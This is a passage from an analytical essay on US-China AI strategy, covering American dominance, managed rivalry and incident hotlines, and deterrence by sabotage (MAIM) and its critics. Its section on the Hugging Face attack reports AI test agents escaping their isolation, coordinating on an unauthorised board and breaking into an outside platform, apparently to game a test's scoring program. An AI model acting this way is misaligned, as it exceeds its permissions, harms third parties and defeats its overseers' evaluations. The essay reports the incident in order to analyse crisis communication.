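In the economic version of leadership, foreign companies and governments build their services on American chips and models, which makes switching expensive and spreads American standards. The administration says open-weight models have geostrategic value because they too could become global standards. A government that wants this kind of lead should sell and publish widely, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted to lock down the laboratories. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response he expected. Nvidia sells its chips to as many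 customers as the rules allow, even though Trump said in December 2026 that the chip was the most powerful weapon in the world and that Nvidia was one reason for America's lead, according to a Russian news item, ПРАЙМ's *Трамп назвал микрочип самой мощной техникой в мире* (2026).

### Would the leader show restraint?

Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, and he trusts democracies because they can correct their mistakes. He warns that a dictator with superintelligence could replace police and soldiers with perfectly obedient machines and never need to fear a coup or a revolt.

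But an American president with the same machines would also depend on fewer people. Courts, Congress and elections might still restrain him, if they could act quickly enough. *Situational Awareness* also proposes that the US government take over the leading laboratories, which would give the executive more of this power. Even so, a country with working checks seems a safer sole leader than a one-party state, which starts with fewer of them. That is a reason to prefer American dominance to Chinese dominance, but it doesn't show that either is better than a world in which each country can resist the other. A writer in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* says he would take an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one, but objects that those aren't the only choices.

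The nuclear precedent is mixed. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use them against the Soviet Union, which supports the restraint premise. But it failed to set the rules during its monopoly, because Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan and built its own bomb. Aschenbrenner cites the later nonproliferation regime as the one path that has worked. American power did much to sustain that regime, but did not impose it on a defeated rival. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the Soviet Union had helped to negotiate it.

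### Time for safety, and time for the rival to react

Supporters of a lasting American lead argue that the danger comes from a close race, in reply to critics who say racing leaves less time to make AI safe. Aschenbrenner writes that the United States would have no margin with a two-month lead, but that with a two-year lead it could stop for six months at a critical point to check its systems. Amodei told ChinaTalk that supporting chip controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed", because his concern is a race between equals.

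This is a good reply if the leader uses its lead to work on safety. In September 2026 Trump instead cited the lead as his reason not to slow down. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but also warned against losing the edge over China. A lead over China also gives an American company no room to slow down if its nearest competitor is American, unless Washington makes them all slow down together. And a pause helps only if researchers can use the time to solve the safety problem. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* argues that research on deceptive behaviour by AI has weakened Aschenbrenner's optimism that they can. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University, calls on the free world to win the race but accepts that any winner would still face existential risks.

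China could also act before the lead became decisive. Aschenbrenner recognises this and expects a strong incentive to disable an enemy's data centres while there is still time, the same incentive on which advocates of deterrence base their case. His answer is the deal offered to China once it is losing, but the timing is very difficult. Until Beijing is sure that it has lost, it has reason to keep racing or to attack. After that, it has little left to bargain with, and it would have to rely on the goodwill of the president who signed the deal, and of every later president, to keep the American promise of noninterference.

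### The view from Beijing

Chinese leaders have long described American policy as an attempt to hold their country down. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "containment, encirclement and suppression". He could cite much of the case for a lasting lead as evidence. Amodei's hope for a unipolar world conflicts with China's official foreign policy, which calls for a multipolar one. The Action Plan includes a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Three days later, according to Cybernews, Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing the technology.

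Xi publicly advocates shared development instead. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026 he said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries. These offers also serve Chinese interests, because developers who build on Chinese open models help make them a standard. Beijing has aimed to lead in AI since 2017, so it can't be objecting to leadership as such.

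Amodei answers the charge of containment by saying he wants to deny China military dominance, not the benefits of AI in medicine or science. The distinction is sincere but hard to put into practice. The same data centre can help design drugs or weapons, so a rule that keeps millions of chips out of China limits both uses. For Beijing, the loss of chips is immediate and certain, while the promised share of the benefits depends on what the winner decides later. That gives China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, whatever Washington says about its intentions.

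## The case for managed rivalry

Supporters of managed rivalry doubt that either country can win the AI race safely. A lead of months probably won't bring dominance, and trying for a longer one could provoke an attack. They also doubt that either government could trust a treaty on frontier AI, because neither can yet see what the other is training. They therefore expect the two powers to keep competing, and see the practical task as preventing accidents, misread signals and misuse of AI by third parties.

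Managed rivalry requires much less trust than a treaty. Each government only has to believe that the other doesn't want an accidental war or a terrorist armed with an engineered virus. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers cooperation on narrow issues where both sides clearly share a risk. She also warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A newsletter article, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, summarises her argument and those of several other Chinese scholars.

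Xi Jinping has used similar language. At the White House in September 2026 he called for a relationship with cooperation as its mainstay, "moderate competition" and "manageable differences", according to Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). But the two governments don't agree on how much competition is moderate. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi said two days later that a fair relationship meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". Many American officials are seeking something very close to such an advantage.

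### Where the interests overlap

RAND researchers have grouped the security problems that AGI could create into five: sudden "wonder weapons", shifts in the balance of power, non-experts able to build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and general instability. The incentives to cooperate vary a lot among these. A decisive new weapon or a jump in economic power benefits one country at the other's expense, so talks can do little about either. But a pandemic started by a small group using AI would kill both Americans and Chinese. Neither government wants to lose control of its own AI systems, though each may think the other is the careless one. Incentives to reduce instability are mixed, because both would lose from an accidental war but either might still gain by keeping its rival nervous.

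Misuse by third parties therefore looks like the easiest place to start. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent started there after the Beijing summit in May 2026, when he said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. But criminals can download open-weight models like anyone else. The most direct way to keep strong models from terrorists would be to stop publishing the models' weights, which neither government has proposed.

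A collection of essays from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, includes the more ambitious idea of an "AI cartel". Members of a cartel restrict supply even though each could profit by cheating. In an AI cartel, the United States and China might keep the most dangerous abilities away from everyone else while still competing with each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set a rough precedent in 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device, when they joined other exporters in talks on restricting nuclear sales while still building warheads to aim at each other.

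But nuclear exporters sold reactors and fuel, which are much harder to copy than a model's weights. Many countries would also resent the arrangement. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that AI governance can't become a closed club of a few technological powers and has to include the Global South.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then held no more for two years. Later in 2024, Joe Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings Institution, 2026) credits Anthropic's Mythos model with reviving interest in talks. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not release the model publicly. A Chinese think tank asked for access, and Amodei refused.

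Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers aircraft, beef and soybeans but doesn't mention AI, though Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for AI. A protocol can be a binding addition to a treaty, but the leaders signed nothing binding on AI in Beijing. Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, yet in mid-July MacCarthy and Schonander were still discussing who might attend the first meeting.

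In September, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit, and officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh among the results of the visit. The governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

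The American text is nearly the same. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

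In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

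Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi calling for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and saying that AI must always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* also reports a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but attributes it to the Chinese side, because Washington had not yet published its own account. Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to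 TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

It is unclear whether AI specialists from the two governments held their own meeting in November. The Korea Times interpreted the promised exchange as the Shenzhen summit itself. If that is right, the dialogue so far has mostly involved presidents and economic officials.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi plans to attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German article for investors, cites a South China Morning Post story of 1 December that lists AI regulation on the agenda for the two leaders' meeting, alongside trade and Taiwan. AI may get little of their time, because several parts of the trade truce expire on 10 January and China has announced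 export controls on some robots from 29 December. Chinese restrictions on certain AI products will reportedly follow.

### How an incident channel would work

The September agreement leaves almost every detail of the incident channel open. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it isn't clear what notifications each side would give (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

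Officials first need to settle what triggers a call. The original American proposal covered AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises Bessent's November speech as describing a channel for either nation to report serious incidents involving its models. These definitions could give different results. For example, a criminal gang might download a Chinese open-weight model and use it to shut down an American hospital. The incident would involve a Chinese model, but Beijing might not know about it and would probably deny that it was China's to report.

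Officials also need a threshold for warning the other side about AI incidents. If they report every fault, the other side will stop reading the reports, but if they wait until they are certain, the warning may arrive after the other side has drawn its own conclusions. A short list of observable events would probably work better than a general phrase like "serious incident". It could include an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, the theft of a model that is good at finding software flaws, and an AI failure that affects military warning systems.

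Berkowitz reports that some people compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teletype link for written messages that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963. An AI channel would also need text, because reading out thousands of network addresses over the phone is impractical. It would need staff to answer messages, understand those addresses and reach a decision-maker at night, but neither government's September text names an office for this. Even if the line works, a government may choose not to answer. In February 2023, Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

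The caller must also decide how much to reveal. A useful warning would include when the incident began, which systems it affected, whether it was continuing and how the victim could stop it. But to explain how an AI agent got in, the caller might have to describe an unrepaired flaw in widely used software, which the receiver's hackers could exploit. A vague message protects such secrets but gives the receiver less to check.

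A government told that its rival's AI carried out a cyberattack without orders may not believe it, because that is the best excuse the rival could offer for an attack it had ordered. That government may also suspect that the rival is trying to learn how much of the attack it has noticed, which a reply would reveal. Even an honest official may be passing on a company's mistaken account of its own system.

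### The Hugging Face attack

An incident in July 2026 illustrates what the channel would have to handle. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. From 11 to 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and data. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked.

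Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's report, the company discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. Because both companies were American, nobody had to consider whether the break-in was an act of war.

If the agents had attacked a Chinese platform instead, Washington could not have warned Beijing for the first nine days, because OpenAI itself didn't know what had happened. Chinese investigators might have traced the traffic to American servers in that time. Beijing would therefore more likely have contacted Washington first, to ask about the attack. Washington's truthful answer would have been that it didn't know, but a guilty government would say the same.

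From 20 July, Washington could have given Beijing a true explanation, but it would have sounded ridiculous. An American official would have had to say that hundreds of AI agents, acting without orders, had worked together to break into a Chinese company, apparently to study a scoring program.

Some of this story would have been easy to check. Washington could have sent the Chinese company a list of the machines involved and when they connected, which the company could have compared with its own records. Washington could also have said that OpenAI had shut the agents down, and Chinese engineers could have watched for further traffic. This evidence would have shown where the attack came from and that it had stopped, but not that nobody had ordered it.

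The evidence on that point would be in OpenAI's instructions to the agents and in the agents' messages to one another. These records could reveal a lot about how OpenAI builds and tests its models, so the company would not want a Chinese intelligence service to read them. Outside investigators could study the records and publish only their conclusions, much as METR did. But METR is an American organisation, and its report came out on 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI had identified its agents. A government under pressure to retaliate might not wait that long.

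In a case like this, the channel would mainly give both governments more time. An early message would give each a reason to investigate before retaliating, and the matching records would make the message a little more credible. Even this depends on the company telling its own government promptly, and Trump's June order on advanced AI relies on voluntary cooperation.

Xiao proposes joint or parallel exercises in which officials from both countries work through an imaginary case of AI agents attacking without orders. This could reduce some of the disbelief, because the real message would be less of a surprise. The exercises would also reveal practical problems, such as the two governments using the same word for different events.

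### What should the talks try to achieve?

Experts disagree about what the dialogue should do apart from handling emergencies. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants it to aim for agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. He also favours tighter export controls but would keep them out of the talks. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, doesn't expect arms control and instead imagines a crisis mechanism in which the governments define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by third parties.

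MacCarthy and Schonander think that even Triolo's plan asks too much for now. They want technical experts from the two governments to meet regularly and share their methods for testing models and reducing risks. The talks would cover cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure. They would exclude export controls, China's open-weight models and Chinese access to American models. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each side would adopt the safety measures it thought sensible, whether or not the other did the same.

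An advantage of managed rivalry is that neither side can cheat, since neither has promised anything. It also has a precedent in the 2024 statements on nuclear weapons, which committed each country only to what it already wanted to do.

It works less well for expensive safety measures. An American company might happily adopt a better Chinese test for faulty code, but it's much less likely to delay a valuable model for six months unless its Chinese competitors do the same. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude a promise of that kind. McGuire's approach at least addresses this problem, though he would have to persuade Beijing to accept limits on its AI while Washington tightened the limits on China's chips. Sharing tests is also risky, because a detailed test of whether a model can help to design a pathogen could teach someone what such a design requires.

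The Chinese experts' positions don't exactly match those of any of the Americans. Xiao's proposals, which include technical exchanges and shared terminology, are close to the Brookings plan. Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao emphasises red lines more. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants the two powers to agree on which uses are unacceptable and then bring in Britain, France and Russia.

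Cai is more concerned with who writes the rules. She supports exchanges on incidents and testing but says China won't accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing from the American side, similarly expect China to see any pressure over its open models as an attempt to hold back its industry.

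None of these scholars speaks for the Chinese government, but their published views suggest that a modest agenda would find support in Beijing's policy circles if it applied equally to both countries. The two governments' announcements so far are closest to the Brookings plan, plus the communications part of Triolo's. They intend to share testing methods and report incidents, but they have published no red lines, and neither has accepted the constraints McGuire wants.

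Much will also depend on who attends. In Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion drifted into trade and politics. They had heard a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, to the new talks, and they recommend that the United States pair officials of suitable rank with people who know how to test a model.

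### Do the talks only buy time for racing?

A critic could say that this diplomacy lets both governments look responsible while their companies keep racing, and there is plenty of evidence for that view. Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, urged the two sides to "check brakes before setting off". In September, just after the two governments agreed on the incident channel, Trump said the United States wouldn't put on the brakes and claimed a lead of a year or more, according to CBS News. Bessent has said that cooperation on military safeguards wouldn't stop either country from seeking a technological advantage. Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, said after Shenzhen that the summit wouldn't change America's choice to compete strategically with China.

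If frontier AI is as dangerous as some of its developers believe, they will be training more dangerous models while negotiators spend a year defining an "incident". The talks could also create false confidence, because a senator who knows that a hotline exists may see less need for a law.

The best reply is that racing doesn't depend on talks. The two governments held no formal discussions of AI risk for two years after Geneva, and neither country's developers slowed down. Cancelling the dialogue would therefore leave the race as it is and remove a means of handling accidents. The Cold War offers some support. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for avoiding collisions and required regular meetings between the two navies. It didn't limit the number of ships, and both navies kept building them, but historians generally credit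 it with reducing dangerous encounters.

An AI accident is harder to manage than two ships on a collision course. The captains could see each other, whereas OpenAI took days to identify its own agents. The reply is also much weaker if the main danger is an AI that its developers can't shut down, because a prompt phone call helps mainly when an accident is limited and the people responsible can still stop it. Managed rivalry also does nothing to keep companies from building such an AI.

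The case for talks is therefore stronger if they can lead to something more. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines and limits on releasing models might follow once the two sides have built some confidence. Washington has shown little interest in going that far. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, responded to the September agreement by warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

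## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage

Talks and hotlines leave each country free to build the strongest AI it can. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals wouldn't tolerate this for long. The paper introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat of sabotage against any bid for dominance. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

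Suppose an American company is about to build superintelligence. China is in danger along with everyone else if the company loses control of the system, and in danger from the United States if it doesn't. Waiting therefore looks bad to Beijing even if it doesn't know which will happen. Washington would reason the same way about a Chinese project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that promises of peaceful use wouldn't help much. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American assurance.

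Strategists describe the degrees of threatened sabotage as an escalation ladder. On the lowest rung, a state spies on the rival's project. Next it might secretly interfere with training to delay the model or make it work badly. If that fails, it can launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strike the data centres themselves. Escalating slowly gives the rival several chances to stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would behave roughly like this by default, but they also want governments to make the arrangement safer. States would say in advance which AI projects alarm them and how they might respond, and would keep discussing those limits. They would accept inspections of data centres and checks on where chips are, and would avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals saw it as a drastic escalation. Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations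 in ASI Deterrence*, lists another measure for people who prefer MAIM to an American race, which is to build data centres far from other important infrastructure so that an attack would kill fewer people.

### Four conditions from the nuclear case

Critics have mostly attacked the comparison with MAD. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and conclude that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison was only a teaching aid. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it becomes dangerous, much as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur therefore doesn't need to survive a first strike or prove who launched it.

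The reply resolves some of the objections. But a government that plans to act first still has to know when to act, see that moment coming, act in time and do lasting damage.

A nuclear launch is an unmistakable red line, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the leader could advance gradually without ever giving its rival an obvious reason to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs does research on better AI with no human researchers involved. That is a sensible place for a line, but it is hard to tell when a company has crossed it, because companies hand over research one task at a time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has tested that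 threshold by taking down the power grid.

The example supports them only in part. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of US infrastructure operators and stayed there, apparently to prepare for a future conflict. Vague threats may have deterred the hackers from destroying infrastructure, but did not keep them out of the networks. The AI companies being deterred are also competing to get as close as they can to the point that would trigger sabotage.

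AI development is harder to monitor than missile launches, which satellites and radar can detect within minutes. Satellites can easily find the largest data centres, which give off a lot of heat and are too big to put underground easily, but they can't show whether the chips are serving customers or designing the next model. A government would need spies or hackers to find that out, and Hendrycks and Khoja think it would succeed because security at most laboratories is lax. MAIM therefore depends partly on the laboratories staying insecure, which also helps thieves and terrorists.

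Nuclear powers can count on responding to an attack because they hide some of their missiles in submarines. Under MAIM, a state's ability to respond depends instead on having enough time to act between noticing a dangerous project and the point at which that project can defend itself. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, says a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, the red line comes too late to be useful.

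The two sides also disagree about the number of targets. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind a few enormous data centres and a fragile chip supply chain. Both could be right, because stopping one leading project might take only a few successful attacks, while holding back a whole country's AI for years would take far more.

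Lasting damage is the condition MAIM meets least well on the lower rungs of its escalation ladder. Engineers save copies of a model as it trains, so they can often restart from the last good one or move the work to another site. The Stuxnet worm, which experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them within months. A destroyed data centre would take much longer to replace. Delaney adds that a saboteur could do lasting harm by claiming to have hidden a flaw in a model, since its owner might then be afraid to use it for military work.

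Mild sabotage is a believable threat, but its target can easily recover. Severe sabotage could delay a project for a long time, but a government might doubt that its rival would dare to use it.

### Would the leader stop?

Iskander Rehman, Mazarr and a third RAND colleague raised a different problem. A country that halts its AI programme out of fear of sabotage loses the programme, just as it would if it carried on and the sabotage succeeded. It therefore might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails.

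Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat should apply only to especially dangerous methods, such as a recursion, which would leave a country free to develop AI in slower ways. Suppose, for illustration, that a decisive lead is worth 100 to Washington, a slower programme 20 and a sabotaged one nothing. Washington would do better by racing if its chance of getting past the saboteurs were above 20%, so China would have to convince it that sabotage would work at least 80% of the time. If stopping meant giving up AI altogether, and that was also worth nothing, Washington would do better by racing at any chance above zero.

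The narrower threat is an improvement, but it requires a success rate that nobody can demonstrate in advance. The prospect of war would make racing even less attractive, but it would also make sabotage less attractive.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM would be useful even against a country determined to race, because that country would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to allow inspections would reveal its intentions. This is plausible, but a country might also refuse because inspectors could steal its methods. A rival that treated every refusal as proof of a bid for dominance would make serious mistakes.

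### Would the other side strike?

The country being sabotaged has deterrents of its own. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 review of American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. Physical strikes would be riskier, because China's known missiles that can reach the American mainland are built to carry nuclear warheads. Officers watching one approach would have little reason to assume it carried anything else.

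Governments have attacked other countries' weapons programmes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and Israel and the United States have attacked nuclear sites in Iran. None of those three countries had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. China now has hundreds of warheads, so the attacks on Iran are a poor guide to what either the United States or China would risk.

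Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, assigns probabilities to the steps of this argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months. If both are true, he gives a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three hold.

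The figures are one person's judgement. Delaney's second step counts only delays caused by attacks, so his estimate could be too low if the threat of attack worked without being carried out. The estimate is still much more favourable than the title of his earlier article with Wildeford suggests. Few other writers on MAIM have said how likely they think it is.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined when states might go to war over AGI. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but find that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another country from getting one. Accounts of MAIM usually describe the follower attacking the leader, but Burdette and Demelash are more worried about a leader attacking a follower that is about to catch up. One possible reason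 for such an attack is that a country that already has AGI would expect to win. If they are right, American strategists should worry about the risk of an attack by their own government as well as by Beijing.

The newsletter Import AI, discussing the same research, concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This is a problem for MAIM's supporters, because their threats work only if leaders in both capitals are convinced that superintelligence would be decisive, and leaders who are convinced of this are the most likely to attack. Few leaders seem convinced at present. Mazarr writes that, by most accounts, Chinese experts don't see a moment of strategic defeat approaching, and that they regard the competition as gradual, with the spread of AI through the economy mattering as much as the strongest model.

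Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. If so, a pre-emptive attack would have little purpose, because no single project would bring dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja think progress could jump once AI does all the research. The dispute over MAIM is largely about whether that jump will happen, which strategists can't settle.

### From a rumour to Taiwan

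Mazarr and his colleagues fear misjudgement most. They imagine each side watching the other's AI "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Russia could be one source of trouble. Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't compete by building its own.

Suppose Russian intelligence hears that an American company has let its AI systems take over the design of their successors. The report is only partly true, because people still approve the important decisions. The RAND crisis exercises run by Predd and colleagues provide some evidence about how officials might react to such a report. The participants who favoured an aggressive response wanted one that would have required bypassing the US government's normal procedures. This evidence is limited because the participants were playing a game, in which they represented Americans rather than Russians.

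Russia then secretly damages the company's next training run. Stuxnet is a precedent for the method. It is conjecture that any government would take such a risk with a nuclear power's most valuable technology.

Suppose American investigators find traces of sabotage that falsely point to China. Something similar but milder happened in 2018, when malware that disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false clues implicating North Korea. Private analysts exposed the forgery within weeks, nobody retaliated against North Korea in the meantime, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A president who believed that weeks could decide the AI race might be less patient. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage can deter without a known author, but a victim that guesses wrong can still start a fight with an innocent country. Secrecy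 also makes the escalation ladder a poor way to communicate, because the victim may not know who is sending the warning or may mistake the damage for an ordinary fault.

If Washington retaliated by disabling a Chinese data centre, it would look to Beijing like an unprovoked first strike. China's leaders would have to decide whether the United States was clearing the way for its own bid for dominance. Governments sometimes respond to hacking with hacking, but they have more often used sanctions and criminal charges, and no cyberattack has yet led to open war between nuclear powers.

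Taiwan is where China could do the most damage to American AI without attacking American territory. A blockade would cut off TSMC's chips, which American companies need far more urgently than any single data centre. This dependence is well documented, but there isn't good evidence that China has decided to exploit it. Doing so would be enormously expensive for China, whose own industries also buy Taiwanese chips. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China and the moderator ruled that this had raised the odds of an invasion. The ruling was the moderator's own judgement, so it doesn't show how Chinese leaders would act.

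The connection could also run the other way. A war over Taiwan might begin for long-standing political reasons, and Delaney suggests that attacks on AI facilities in the United States would then seem much less outlandish. This scenario is probably the more likely of the two because it doesn't depend on a mistaken rumour or false clues.

Hendrycks and Khoja would say that MAIM does not cause these problems, because poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that their proposed talks and inspections are meant to reduce the confusion. They have a point about the inspections, which would help with or without threats of sabotage. The threats are harder to defend, because training runs fail for many innocent reasons and a government whose rival has threatened sabotage will suspect it every time.

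### Riding out a rival's lead

In nuclear planning, a force that can ride out an attack doesn't have to fire at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply a similar idea to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Karl Mueller was the third member of the RAND team that criticised MAIM. He and Frelinger think the expectation of an overwhelming prize for the first country to reach AGI is a serious risk to the United States. Their strategy aims to let the United States avoid disaster whoever gets ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons.

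Suppose American intelligence reports in 2029 that a Chinese laboratory has made a major advance in AI. Under MAIM, the president has to decide quickly whether to sabotage it. Under Rideout, the president could wait if the power grid, the armed forces and American data centres could withstand whatever the new system might do. Waiting would also give analysts time to find out whether the report was true.

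Mazarr proposes a similar approach called Resilient Equilibrium. He adds better intelligence, continued investment in AI and formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI programmes. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because peace then rested on each side's ability to retaliate after being attacked, whereas MAIM builds striking first into the system. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a more competitive argument for the same kind of policy, which is that a resilient country might lose the initial race to advanced AI and still pull ahead later.

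Resilience is useful even if AGI never comes, because hospitals and power companies need better protection from hackers anyway. It also doesn't require anyone to recognise the decisive moment, as MAIM does, and that requirement is MAIM's greatest weakness.

Rideout requires defences that keep up with weapons nobody has seen yet. If the leader's advantage grew fast enough, each month of waiting would leave the other country less able to resist, and following Rideout would mean losing. Rideout also does little about an AI that escapes human control, since resilience may limit the damage but won't stop the laboratory from building it.

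Hardening could also make a crisis worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is otherwise sympathetic to deterrence, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection as evidence of bad intentions. A rival that no longer feared for its survival would have less reason to fire those missiles, so Rideout works best if both countries do it. The United States would have to accept, and perhaps even welcome, a China that was better protected against American attack, a position few officials in Washington express.

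### Telling rivals what the response would be

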